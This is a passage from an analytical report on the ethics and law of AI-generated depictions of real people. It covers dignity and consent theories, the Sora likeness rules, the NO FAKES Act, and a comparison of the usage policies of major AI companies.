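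Keren-Paz would treat such pictures as a breach of privacy. He compares a private subject to a gene and the different versions of it to the gene's variants, so if the subject is private, every version is too, whether true or false. English privacy law already largely works this way. He also makes the practical argument that a woman who must prove a nude is false has to argue in court about what her body really looks like, which is the thing she wanted strangers to stop discussing. The American lawyer Melville Nimmer wrote in 1968 that a woman whose face had been put on someone else's nude body would be no less humiliated than if the photograph were real.

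Keren-Paz is less sure about what he calls "known fakes", which viewers know or should know are not real. His main example of the harm they do is Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist. After a pornographic fake of her went viral, she went to hospital with heart palpitations and anxiety, and later said she had begun to censor herself. She could tell the body was not hers, but many who shared the video may have thought it was. Her case is therefore better evidence that pornographic fakes cause harm than that they do so when nobody believes them.

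### Whether a label makes a fake less wrong

The main study in Kugler and Pace's *Deepfake Privacy* (2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos made without the consent of the person shown. It compared pornographic videos with non-pornographic ones, and videos labelled as fictional with unlabelled ones. Among the non-pornographic videos, it also compared those showing inherently defamatory conduct, such as illegal drug use, with the others.

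Labelling a pornographic deepfake as fictional did not make respondents think it less wrongful. They considered such videos extremely harmful, and an overwhelming majority wanted criminal penalties for the makers. Respondents judged other deepfakes substantially less wrongful if they were labelled as fictional or if their content was not defamatory.

If respondents had doubted that labels would stay attached, they would have discounted the label on the drug video too. A stronger objection is that ratings for the pornographic videos were so high that a small improvement would have been hard to detect. But if respondents had cared only about deception, the label would have produced a large improvement.

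In a follow-up study, respondents wanted people who make deepfakes to face civil as well as criminal liability. In another, they judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. Kugler and Pace argue that American courts should therefore treat bans on pornographic deepfakes like bans on "revenge porn", and that other deepfakes probably have to be left to defamation law. Liability for those other deepfakes would mostly depend on deception, while the ban on pornographic ones would apply even if nobody was fooled.

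Later research has mostly been on other questions. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, ran a preregistered experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia, but they varied the victim's gender and race, not the label. The result about labels therefore rests mainly on one American survey. A survey can't settle whether its respondents are right, but this one does show that the objection to a labelled nude is common.

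### Objections

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a commonplace worry that dignity is too vague to enforce. It quotes the legal scholar Oscar Schachter, who observed in 1983 that people assume they can recognise a violation of dignity without being able to define it. That assumption is little help to someone writing instructions for an image filter, because two reviewers can both be certain of their judgement and still disagree.

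The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Edward White suggest a way round this in *The Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts*. They concede that judges and scholars have hardly analysed the idea of dignity behind these torts, but argue that tort law can still protect it one specific claim at a time. *A Missing Piece of the Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts* (2019) adds that some dignitary claims survived by moving into public accommodations statutes, which, for example, forbid businesses to turn people away because of their race. A judge can apply such a statute without a theory of dignity. A company could likewise forbid nude pictures of real people who haven't consented, without mentioning dignity in the rule.

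Dignity works well as a standard for nudes and badly for a cartoon of the president as a baby. In *The Offensiveness Torts*, Abraham and White (2023) propose that the victim or an observer must plausibly react with "How dare you?", and they accept that what provokes this reaction varies by culture. A president's supporters, perhaps half the country, might react that way to the cartoon. So dignity can justify firm rules about a few kinds of picture, but an instruction to protect dignity is not enough to guide a filter.

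If dignity means a standing that everyone has equally, a minister has no more of it than a bus driver, and neither has a right to anyone's esteem. This is a reason to doubt the related fear that powerful people will use dignity to escape ridicule, as they might if it still meant rank.

Keren-Paz tests the distinction on a leaflet for a 2015 rock concert in Israel. It showed Ayelet Shaked, then a right-wing member of parliament, half undressed and wearing an armband that resembled a swastika, above wordplay calling her a prostitute. He considers the armband fair, if vile, because somebody could honestly believe that her politics were fascist. The undressing was unrelated to anything she had said or done, and he argues that people use this tactic disproportionately against women and that it hurts them more. But he would allow a naked picture of Donald Trump, because he regards Trump's sexual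 behaviour as predatory and so a fair target.

Asking whether the insult relates to the target's conduct is a sensible way to protect mockery, whatever value ridicule has in itself, but it would be hard to do at scale. A filter would need data on the politician's record and a way to assess what that record justifies, and reviewers from opposing parties would seldom agree. Shaked became a minister within months, and her spokesperson responded only by wishing the publishers good mental health.

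The wrong is harder to explain when nobody else ever sees the picture. The philosopher Carl Öhman imagines a man who makes a pornographic deepfake from a woman's public photographs, using technology that guarantees that neither she nor anyone else will ever learn of it. Öhman expects most people to think the man does something wrong, even though it is hard to find any harm.

Kirkpatrick replies that an act can wrong someone without harming them. A trespasser who walks through your house and leaves no trace has wronged you, and so has a friend who promised not to photograph you and then did it in secret. He thinks the deepfake is similar, because its maker treats the woman's identity as material to use as he likes. He admits that some readers won't share this intuition and that he has no argument that would compel them to.

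Keren-Paz agrees that harmless wrongs exist, but he regards a fake made for private use as fantasy in physical form and thinks that punishing fantasy would be oppressive. Kirkpatrick answers that a deepfake, unlike a daydream, exists outside its maker's head. That difference is real, but it matters most because a deepfake can leak. Keren-Paz would hold the maker strictly liable if the picture leaked, even by accident, and thinks that merely telling the woman depicted that it exists might justify liability.

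This disagreement matters less for an AI company, because the secrecy guaranteed in Öhman's thought experiment does not exist in practice. A company has no control over a realistic nude once it hands over the file, so it can refuse because of how the picture may be used, without deciding whether an unseen picture wrongs anyone.

### A degrading picture that its subject agreed to

Suppose a woman signs a release allowing a website to sell a labelled deepfake of her naked on a dog's lead. She understands the terms and nobody pressures her. The label means nobody is fooled, but most people would still call the picture degrading.

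Suppose a woman agrees to a deepfake of herself for a fee. On Kirkpatrick's view, she can consent even if the deepfake harms her, and her permission means its maker does not wrong her. Virtual domination also seems not to apply, since Rini and Cohen define it by the absence of consent. Her choice is compatible with the view that dignity is inalienable, because she remains a person with claims on others and has only waived one of them. A company that refused to make the picture for the sake of her dignity would be overriding her own decision in order to respect her.

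The remaining concern is the effect on other people. Feminist critics such as Andrea Dworkin and Catharine MacKinnon argued that pornography teaches men to see women as playthings, and Rini and Cohen note that women in general never agreed to how it presents them, even if particular performers did. If that argument is right, a company has a reason to refuse the picture, but it has the same reason to refuse a picture of an invented woman on a lead. The argument therefore belongs in a rule about pornography, not in one about real people.

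## Consent: who decides how a person may be depicted

A picture can also be used without consent even when it degrades nobody. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared without her permission on 25,000 posters advertising Franklin Mills flour. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining right of publicity*, recounts that the backlash led to a state law the following year. The law, which still applies, forbids using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

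Anyone with an image model can now do what the flour company did. A bakery could generate a realistic advertisement in which a famous marathon runner, looking fit and cheerful, bites into one of its rolls. The bakery labels the picture as synthetic but never contacts her. A television show could use the same model for a sketch in which a newsreader loses his trousers on air and cries for his mother. He has read the script, laughed and signed a release.

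A rule that protected only dignity would allow the advertisement and might block the sketch. A rule that required only consent would block the advertisement and allow the sketch, which is probably closer to what most people want. The newsreader can decide for himself whether the joke is worth it. What the bakery has done wrong is less obvious, since the picture is labeled as synthetic and portrays the runner favorably.

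### What is wrong with not asking

The runner's complaint can't be only about the lost fee, because a person whose face has no commercial value can still object to its use on a poster. Philosophers have offered explanations for this objection that don't depend on money.

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter (2021) argues that it is wrong to use digital data of people's faces or voices to portray them in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed. She doesn't think deepfakes are inherently wrong, and judges each one by whether the person would object, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. Suppose a bakery uses a deepfake of a runner in an advertisement without asking her. If she has coeliac disease and campaigns for gluten-free food, the advertisement is plainly wrong. If she loves the bakery and would have said yes, the main reason for calling it wrong disappears.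 This account is awkward for a company to apply because anyone can claim that she would have agreed, and the claim is hard to check.

The philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, whose view Kirkpatrick discusses, argue that each of us has a right that others not tamper with our social identity, which is roughly who we are to other people. They base this right on our interest in controlling our own relationships. Distributing a deliberately false representation of a person without consent violates the right. They call this a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against the act but other reasons can outweigh it.

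The advertisement tampers with the runner's social identity if people come to associate her with the bakery, as the bakery presumably intended. Story and Jenkins don't object to fakes with no social significance, such as a popular clip that puts Jim Carrey's face on Tobey Maguire in a dull scene from *Spider-Man*.

Kirkpatrick thinks this account misses two kinds of case in which the person depicted is wronged. In the first, the baker makes the picture and never shows it to anyone, so the runner's social identity doesn't change. In the second, she really does buy a roll there every Saturday and the bakery re-creates one of those visits exactly, so the picture conveys nothing false about her. Kirkpatrick's own examples are pornographic, but his reasoning applies equally to the bakery's pictures.

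Kirkpatrick's explanation builds on the philosopher David Owens, who argues that people have an interest in deciding what others may do, separate from any interest in how things turn out. On this view, the harmless trespasser wrongs a homeowner by ignoring her say over who comes in. Kirkpatrick applies the idea to faces and voices. People act in public through their faces and voices, so each person has an interest in being the only author of the actions that others attribute to them. He calls using someone's face to generate a performance they never gave "algorithmic conscription".

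He compares it to a forged cheque. A owes B £50 and intends to pay. Before A does, B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. B has received only what A owed, but has still wronged A by making a payment that was A's to make.

The three accounts agree when the runner would hate the advertisement and it changes how people see her, but they differ when the details change.

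| The bakery's advertisement | Unwilling portrayal (de Ruiter's account) | Tampering with social identity | Usurped authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runner would hate it | Wrong | Wrong, if it affects how people see her | Wrong |
| She would have agreed, but nobody asked | Probably not wrong | Wrong, if it affects how people see her | Wrong |
| It accurately re-creates a real visit | Depends on whether she would object | Not wrong | Wrong |
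| The baker makes it and shows nobody | Depends on whether she would object | Probably not wrong | Wrong |

Kirkpatrick's view comes closest to the ordinary idea of consent, that you have to ask first. His comparison with forgery is less convincing for fakes that carry a label. He says that a forged signature wrongs its owner even if the bank spots it, and that admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible. That is true when someone tries to pass a forged cheque. But a novelty cheque signed in a billionaire's name, with "VOID" printed across it, is hardly a forgery, and the labelled advertisement looks more like the novelty cheque. The runner can still reasonably want the final say over whether her face is used to sell rolls, but the forgery analogy gives that claim little support.

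### Biography, journalism and caricature

Writers and artists have generally not needed permission to portray people. An unauthorised biography can put its subject's face on the cover and describe their divorce. A newspaper can print a photograph of a minister leaving court, and a cartoonist can draw him with a snout. If people had general authority over their likenesses, the minister could forbid both the photograph and the cartoon, and people with the most to hide would refuse permission most often.

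All three accounts can deal with ordinary biography and journalism. De Ruiter's proposed right protects against the manipulation of hyper-realistic digital representations, so it doesn't cover an unaltered photograph, even one the minister dislikes. Story and Jenkins object only to deliberately false representations, which honest reporting avoids. Caricature is harder for them, since the snout in a caricature is deliberately false. They could reply that the value of political comment outweighs the wrong. They also worry most about fakes that are hard to doubt, and a caricature with a snout is easy to recognize as false.

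Kirkpatrick answers the objection at greater length. He considers a customer who shows a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, a hobbyist who paints a realistic portrait of a celebrity from a public photograph, and an animator who draws a crude caricature of a politician. He thinks none of them wrongs anyone. The painter and the animator use their own skill to interpret their subject, and their work doesn't purport to be something the subject did. He calls this "depiction", in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this report. He calls a deepfake a "simulation" because software processes the subject's biometric data to manufacture a performance.

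This answer relies on two tests, which are how a picture was made and whether it appears to show something the subject really did. Both tests give the same result for an oil painting, and also for a deepfake video, but they conflict when a user asks an image model for the president as a cartoon baby. Nobody could mistake the cartoon for something the president did, but the model learned his face from photographs and the user only typed a sentence. If the method matters most, a cartoonist may draw the baby but the user may not request it, even if the two pictures look the same. Going by appearance would be more sensible, and the view would then restrict only realistic fakes.

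Even then, a consent rule has trouble with some journalism. Suppose a court finds that a minister took a bribe in a car park, and a broadcaster generates a realistic, clearly labelled reconstruction from the trial record. Story and Jenkins would not object, because the reconstruction is accurate. The factors de Ruiter lists conflict, since the minister would object but the broadcaster deceives nobody and means to inform. For Kirkpatrick, neither accuracy nor a label removes the wrong, so the minister has a legitimate grievance. Yet the broadcaster could hire an actor to play the same scene without asking the minister. Kirkpatrick could say that the public interest outweighs the minister's grievance, but then somebody has to judge the public interest, and the minister's refusal no longer decides whether the depiction is allowed.

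The law professor Jennifer Rothman accepts that kind of judgement from the start. In *Reframing Deepfakes* (2026), she argues that the law should not bar every unauthorised deepfake, particularly when the public isn't deceived and the fake comments on politics or tells a creative story about historical events. She thinks protection for speech should be weakest when a fake is likely to pass as authentic, and limited when it could replace the work of the person depicted. These standards favour allowing the bribery reconstruction and the cartoon baby, but they count against the bakery's advertisement, which doesn't comment on the runner and replaces a job she might have taken.

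Consent therefore works better as a default requirement for realistic depictions than as a veto over every portrayal. The requirement still needs exceptions, and the strongest candidates are labelled or obvious fakes used to comment on the person shown.

### How a company finds out whether someone agreed

A company that wants consent must decide whether to depict people who have said nothing. An opt-in rule prevents this until they agree, while an opt-out rule allows it until they object. The company must also decide what counts as evidence of consent. It can take the user's word, or it can require the person depicted to enrol and check that person's identity.

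| Arrangement | Who has to act | Position of someone who has never heard of the product | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | The person depicted | Strangers can depict them | They find out too late, or never |
| Opt-in on the user's assurance | The user | Strangers can depict them by ticking a box | The user lies |
| Opt-in with verified enrolment | The person depicted | Nobody can depict them, if the filters work | The filters miss a face, or block legitimate satire |

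A tick-box offers little more protection than opt-out to people who don't know the product exists. But it does make the user responsible for a false statement, which may deter some people and gives the company a clear reason to ban others.

OpenAI tried versions of all these arrangements between 2025 and 2026. When it added image generation to ChatGPT through GPT-4o, it created an opt-out list for anyone the model could depict. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the decision in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She described a general move away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and towards preventing real-world harm.

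Jang wrote that public figures were tricky because news, satire and the interests of the person depicted overlap. OpenAI wanted one policy for everybody and did not want to decide who was "important enough" for special protection. A list let people decide for themselves. Jang also thought that employees of AI labs should not be the ones to decide what other people may create. She was wary of making people justify small pleasures, such as better memes, against hypothetical worst cases.

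These are good reasons for not refusing every picture of a public figure. An opt-out list leaves room for satire, at least until the target objects, without requiring a filter to recognise it. But if the list blocks every picture of a politician who joins it, it blocks satire as well as fake arrest photographs. Giving everyone the same right to opt out also doesn't make it equally easy to use. A film star has an agent who can watch for new products and fill in the forms, but a schoolteacher usually doesn't. One reader commenting on the post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. A model usually can't draw such people from their names alone, but it can from an uploaded photograph. To enforce an opt-out against uploads, a company would have to recognise the faces of everyone on its list, which means storing biometric data about people who wanted to be left alone.

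### Sora and the limits of an opt-in rule

OpenAI had a stricter rule for living people in Sora, its video app, which launched with the Sora 2 model on 30 September 2025. The rule did not work well at first. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that users generated footage of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, although he had not opted in. Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union.

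On 20 October, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and representatives of talent agencies issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations" and strengthened its safeguards. It also promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns*. That article's summary, which announces that Sora will "no longer" allow celebrity likenesses, could give the impression that OpenAI switched to opt-in that month. But the statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces, dates the opt-in policy for voices and likenesses "from the start". October brought better enforcement of an existing rule. (Estates of dead public figures still had to ask OpenAI to block them.)

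Until then, Cranston's position had been much like that of a person under an opt-out rule, because nothing changed until someone noticed the videos and complained. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, had criticised that burden in the related copyright dispute, when Sora users were making videos of SpongeBob SquarePants preparing illegal drugs. According to MPR News (2025), he thought rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material. It is at least as hard for an ordinary person to find every video of their own face.

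OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes two routes to consent in Sora as of March 2026. Under the first, people could create a "character" from their own appearance and voice, choose who could use it, and withdraw access at any time. They could also view and delete any video that included their character, including other users' drafts. The app aimed to block depictions of public figures who had not created a character. Under the second, users could upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that everyone pictured had consented.

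OpenAI placed tighter limits on videos made from uploaded photographs than on those made from characters. This was sensible, because a user's assurance is weaker evidence of consent than the person's own enrolment. People with characters could switch on stricter settings that limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. A comedian could leave those settings off and a judge could turn them on, so OpenAI didn't have to choose a single standard of dignity for both. Withdrawing access to a character could not remove copies that someone had already saved and posted elsewhere.

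OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, about a month after publishing this description, so the arrangement had little time to prove itself.

### Consent in the law

Rothman's four categories of deepfake include unauthorised, authorised and fictional ones. *Unauthorised* deepfakes include "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd and that people mistook for a genuine release. *Authorised* ones include the music video in which Eminem dances with a younger digital version of himself. *Fictional* ones show people who don't exist, such as the AI "actress" Tilly Norwood, so a company has nobody to ask for consent.

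She calls the remaining category *deceptively authorised*. Here somebody has legal permission to make the fake, but the person depicted never knowingly approved that use. For example, a company called Lovo told two voice actors that their recordings were for "research purposes only", then cloned their voices and offered the clones to its customers. Such permission can also come from a parent, an old employment contract or unread terms of service. Rothman argues that these fakes injure people just as unauthorised ones do, and she wants the law to take into account whether the person truly agreed as well as whether the public is deceived.

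American law already protects consent through the *right of publicity*, a set of state rules against using someone's identity without permission. Rothman finds some version of it in almost every state, counting the closely related privacy claim for appropriating a person's identity. Rijo cites a narrower count of 35 states as of 2020. Under California's common law, a person must show that the defendant used their identity, gained some advantage from it, lacked consent and caused injury. The advantage need not be commercial, and the use need not have deceived anyone. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig beside a letter board. One judge, Alex Kozinski, warned that the right had grown too broad.

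The runner would have a good claim against the bakery in most states, but someone whose enemy posts a non-commercial fake may not. New York's law covers only advertising and trade, as it has since the Roberson affair, though a federal court allowed the Lovo actors' claims under it to proceed. Ordinary people may also struggle to prove a financial loss, although California's statute offers at least $750. Rothman points out that the right does nothing about an authorised fake that deceives the public, because it belongs to the person depicted or, in some states, to whoever bought it. The politician who approves an unlabelled video of herself speaking Polish would have no reason to sue.

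Tennessee went further in 2024 with a law that also covers tools whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without authorisation. A website for cloning one singer fits that description much better than a general image model does. Deception matters as well as consent in the law's exception for films and other audiovisual works, which may represent real people unless the maker intends to create, and does create, the false impression of an authentic recording.

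The U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026), or NO FAKES Act, would give people a national right to sue over realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance that they had not authorised. Online platforms would have to remove such replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

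The bill excludes news reporting, parody and criticism, but a platform may remove a parody before anyone decides whether it is one. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the person who posted it can then file a counter-notice, and the platform must restore the parody if the complainant doesn't sue within 14 days. A knowingly false counter-notice carries a penalty of at least $25,000. A parody about the news may no longer be topical after two weeks, and some people with a good defence will not want to risk the penalty. In *Tell Congress*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) says the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of replicas.

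Rothman raised a different objection to the 2025 version, arguing that it could encourage deceptively authorised fakes because it allowed broad, long-term licences that representatives could grant without consulting the person depicted. The 2026 bill requires written licences that describe the intended uses specifically, and limits them to ten years during the person's lifetime, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026). Those terms help only if courts read "specifically" strictly. Rothman had already asked whether a phrase as loose as "in audio-visual works" would be specific enough under the earlier bill. Ten years is also a long time for an aspiring actor to be bound by a licence signed at 19.

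Denmark has proposed a similar right through copyright law. Its draft would require a person's consent before anyone shares a realistic digital imitation of them, and would protect foreigners as well as Danes. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that protection would last for 50 years after death, with caricature, satire, parody and pastiche exempt in principle. The draft would also make imitations easier to remove by giving people a legal basis to report them through the EU's existing procedures for illegal content. Because it regulates sharing, it might not cover the baker who keeps his picture to himself. The draft set 1 July 2026 as its starting date, but a month earlier the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) still called the rules "proposed".

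## What the published policies say about real people in general

A company can restrict depictions of real people through its usage policy, which already binds everyone who uses its models, without waiting for the NO FAKES Act or Denmark's copyright reform. These policies typically combine a general clause on likeness or impersonation with narrower clauses on topics such as sexual content and elections.

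Two earlier examples help show what a general clause covers. The marathon runner never agreed to appear in the bakery's labelled advertisement, so a rule about consent should stop it. The comedian agreed to the fake clip of himself drunk on stage but posts it as genuine, so a rule about deception should stop him.

### OpenAI's two conditions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, bar the use of someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". This is a *conjunctive rule*, which applies only if both conditions hold. The unlabelled picture of the candidate's arrest meets both, since the candidate has not consented and viewers could take it for a photograph. The bakery's advertisement lacks consent but would not confuse viewers, and the comedian's clip could confuse viewers but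 has consent, so the clause seems to cover neither.

The clause might still cover the advertisement, because OpenAI doesn't define "confuse authenticity". Viewers who read the label know that the picture is synthetic, but they may still assume that the runner agreed to it and was paid. If that counts as confusion, the clause applies. The word "could" also makes the clause's scope unclear, since anyone can crop out a label. A strict reviewer might decide that every realistic picture could confuse somebody, and the clause would then require consent for all of them.

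OpenAI separately bars "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", which probably covers the comedian if he means to fool people. The likeness clause seems mainly to add cases in which nobody intends to deceive. A user who wants the arrest picture as a joke for one friend is not deceiving anyone, but the picture could confuse the next people who see it, and the candidate never agreed to it. The likeness clause doesn't depend on the user's intentions, which is an advantage because a model can rarely determine them.

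The two clauses also appear to protect different people. OpenAI lists likeness under privacy, next to bans on facial recognition databases and social scoring, which suggests concern for the person depicted. It lists deceit and impersonation in a passage about people's ability to make decisions about their own lives, where the victim is the audience.

Neither clause covers degradation. A labelled picture of a colleague eating from a dog bowl would not confuse anyone, so to prohibit it OpenAI would have to rely on its ban on "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". One unkind picture may not amount to harassment.

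OpenAI has kept the likeness clause while its image models have improved. The clause had the same wording in OpenAI's *Usage policies* of October 2025, and the *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on topics such as model training, teenagers and national security, but none on likeness. OpenAI released Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 between those two versions.

### Editing and generating

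Elsewhere, OpenAI requires consent whether or not a picture could confuse anyone. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, forbid customers from using its "Visual Capabilities" to reproduce anyone's likeness "without express consent and all necessary rights". OpenAI defines those capabilities as its models' ability to accept images and videos as input, so on a narrow reading the clause applies when a user uploads a picture but not when they only type a prompt.

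The terms for Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions, are stricter. Customers need express consent to reproduce a person's voice and must disclose that the speech is AI-generated. The comedian could not use this tool to pass off a fake recording of himself as real.

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated in July, made a similar distinction more openly. Users may not edit images or videos of any real person without that person's "explicit consent". But the page notes that GPT-4o can often generate a public figure from a text prompt, and it offers a form for public figures who object. Editing was therefore opt-in for everyone, while generating public figures was opt-out. The guidance predates OpenAI's current image models, so it may not describe how they work now.

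Under these rules, a user could get a photograph of the president in a green tie by typing a request, unless the president had opted out. A user who uploaded the president's official portrait and asked for the tie to be made green would need his explicit consent, even if the two pictures were almost identical.

There are sensible reasons to be more careful with uploads. They let users depict a schoolteacher as easily as a film star, and an edited photograph keeps much of the original's real detail, which can make it more convincing. These reasons justify protecting the schoolteacher, but they don't explain why users should need the president's consent to change a tie in a real photograph but not to generate a picture of the president wearing one.

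The editing rule is also too broad for ordinary use. Someone who brightens a wedding photograph of 80 guests would need consent from all 80. OpenAI doesn't seem to enforce the rule that way. In the system card for Images 2.5, OpenAI promotes the model's ability to change an image's setting or style while keeping more of its details. OpenAI checks the uploaded image and the prompt together to evaluate "potential malicious edits". Testing for malice is different from testing for lack of consent, and more practical for a filter, because nothing in the wedding photograph shows which guests agreed to the edit.

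In its terms for Copilot, its consumer chatbot, Microsoft tells users not to "create or edit images, voice, or video of other people" without their permission, and gives deepfakes as an example. Because the rule requires consent, the bakery could not make its advertisement even with a label. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid a watercolour of a president planting a tree, which Microsoft presumably does not intend.

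### Consent that a company can check

Microsoft has more detailed rules for businesses that build products on its models. Version 2.0 of its *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct*, from April 2025, bars customers from impersonating anyone "without explicit and valid consent". It also requires them to disclose that voices, images and videos are synthetic, so that people are unlikely to take them for authentic.

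This combination is stricter than OpenAI's likeness clause, which applies only when a depiction both lacks consent and could confuse people. A Microsoft customer can break the code by failing on either count. The comedian's consent would not excuse him from disclosing that the clip is fake. The bakery has made that disclosure, so its advertisement breaks the code only if a labelled picture counts as impersonation, which is doubtful.

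Some of Microsoft's other rules do not follow this pattern. Customers may not build chatbots that are "personas of specific people" without those people's explicit consent, even if every user knows that the chatbot is a machine. This consent rule covers text, so it would stop a business from offering a clearly labelled imitation of a living novelist who has not consented.

The code bars simulating the voice or image of politicians and government officials "even with their consent". The code it replaced, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech*, contained the same ban. Since consent makes no difference, the reason for the ban must be something else, most likely deception.

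Microsoft requires checks on consent when a customer offers personalised synthetic voices to people outside its own organisation. A person who wants a synthetic copy of their voice must first read aloud a statement from Microsoft acknowledging the use of their voice. They then record the training material in the customer's app, from a script the app generates afresh each time. The customer must prevent them from using existing recordings, and a technical check compares the voice in the statement with the voice in the training material.

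Each person may copy only their own voice, and can later have it removed from the training data, the model and the product. Someone who has downloaded an actor's podcast can't just upload it and tick a box, because the check requires the speaker to read a script. They might still pass by having another company's clone of the actor's voice read it, but that takes more effort than ticking a box falsely.

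### Rules against misleading an audience

Anthropic's rules have changed more than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had no clause about impersonating particular people. Its rules on deceptive content barred users from presenting the model's output as human-generated or convincing people that they were talking to a human.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective that June, added a ban on impersonating "real entities" or creating fake personas to mislead others about the origin of content "without consent or legal right". Like OpenAI's rule, the ban applied only when someone both intended to mislead and lacked permission. But a legal right counted as permission even without the person's consent. A company with a broad old contract covering an actor's name might have had the right to use it in a way the actor never knowingly approved. Rothman calls such uses deceptively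 authorised.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The policy bars impersonating "real individuals or entities" to falsely attribute content or to "mislead audiences about its origin", with an exception for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. The clause no longer mentions consent or legal right, so it now covers only deceptive impersonation.

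Anthropic made the clause stricter by removing the exception for consent. The 2024 clause allowed a misleading imitation if the person depicted had consented, and the current one does not. Imitations that mislead nobody were outside the clause in 2024, even without consent, and still are.

A singer might, for example, let her staff use Claude, Anthropic's model, to answer fan mail in her name, leading fans to believe she wrote the letters herself. The 2024 impersonation clause would not have covered the letters because she consented, although the separate ban on passing off output as human might have. The 2026 clause covers them whether or not she consents. The case is less clear if she reads, corrects and signs each draft, because she has arguably made the words her own.

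Anthropic also moved the ban on posing as a human. In 2024 it placed the ban among its privacy and identity clauses, where it remained in the September 2025 version described in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. Since November 2026 the ban has been part of the impersonation clause, under the heading of disinformation. Anthropic now treats both kinds of impersonation mainly as wrongs to the audience.

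These clauses matter less at Anthropic than they would at a company that sells image or voice generators, because Claude mainly produces text and code. Typical cases are invented quotations, letters and social media posts. A quotation is weaker evidence than a photograph or a recording, but a convincing fake letter can still do damage.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, also uses deception as its test. It bars "impersonating an individual (living or dead) without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". The clause doesn't cover the bakery's advertisement, because it is labelled. It also doesn't cover the arrest picture if the user wants it only as a private joke, even if a friend later posts it and fools thousands of people. OpenAI's "could confuse" wording handles that case better because it doesn't depend on the user's intent.

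Google's policy barely covers consent to being depicted in general. It bars using personal data or biometrics without "legally-required consent", which leaves the question to local law. But Google's help page about enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, gives "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of misuse. A baker would conclude from the policy alone that a label was enough, but after reading the help page he would think he needed the runner's permission.

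Google also says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. That could help a broadcaster who wants to reconstruct the minister's bribery in the car park, though Google decides which benefits are substantial.

### Harm, degradation and legal rights

Midjourney, which sells an image generator, bases its rule on harm to the person depicted. Its *Community Guidelines* forbid pictures of any real person, celebrity or not, that "could be used to harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm". The rule applies whether or not the picture deceives anyone or the person consented to it. It handles the picture of the colleague with the dog bowl well, and it probably permits the flattering advertisement unless a lost fee counts as harm. Its weakness is the phrase "could be used", because somebody could use almost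 any realistic portrait to harass the person in it.

Midjourney applies nearly the same test to editing. Users of its Editor may not manipulate images of real people in ways that "could lead to harassment, abuse, or harm", so they can brighten a wedding photograph without asking every guest. This rule is more workable for everyday edits than requiring explicit consent, but it gives less protection to a person whose photograph a stranger turns into an advertisement.

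Midjourney's rules also cover images that a user deletes, hides or makes on a private server. A degrading picture that the user never shows anyone can therefore break the rules, whether or not it wrongs its subject. Separate clauses forbid using generated images to deceive anyone or intentionally misleading recipients about where the images came from.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective 14 August, bars violations of a person's privacy or "right to publicity" and then gives examples. Besides sexual depictions, they include "deceptively impersonating a real person" and depicting someone in a defamatory manner or in a false light. The examples combine deception with injury to the person, as the torts of defamation and false light do.

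The general ban covers more than its examples. Using someone's likeness can violate their right of publicity even if it deceives nobody, so the labelled advertisement would probably break the policy wherever the runner has such a right. Where she has no such right, she would have much less protection. To follow the rule, users also have to know something about the law, and most people who ask Grok for a picture have probably never heard of false light.

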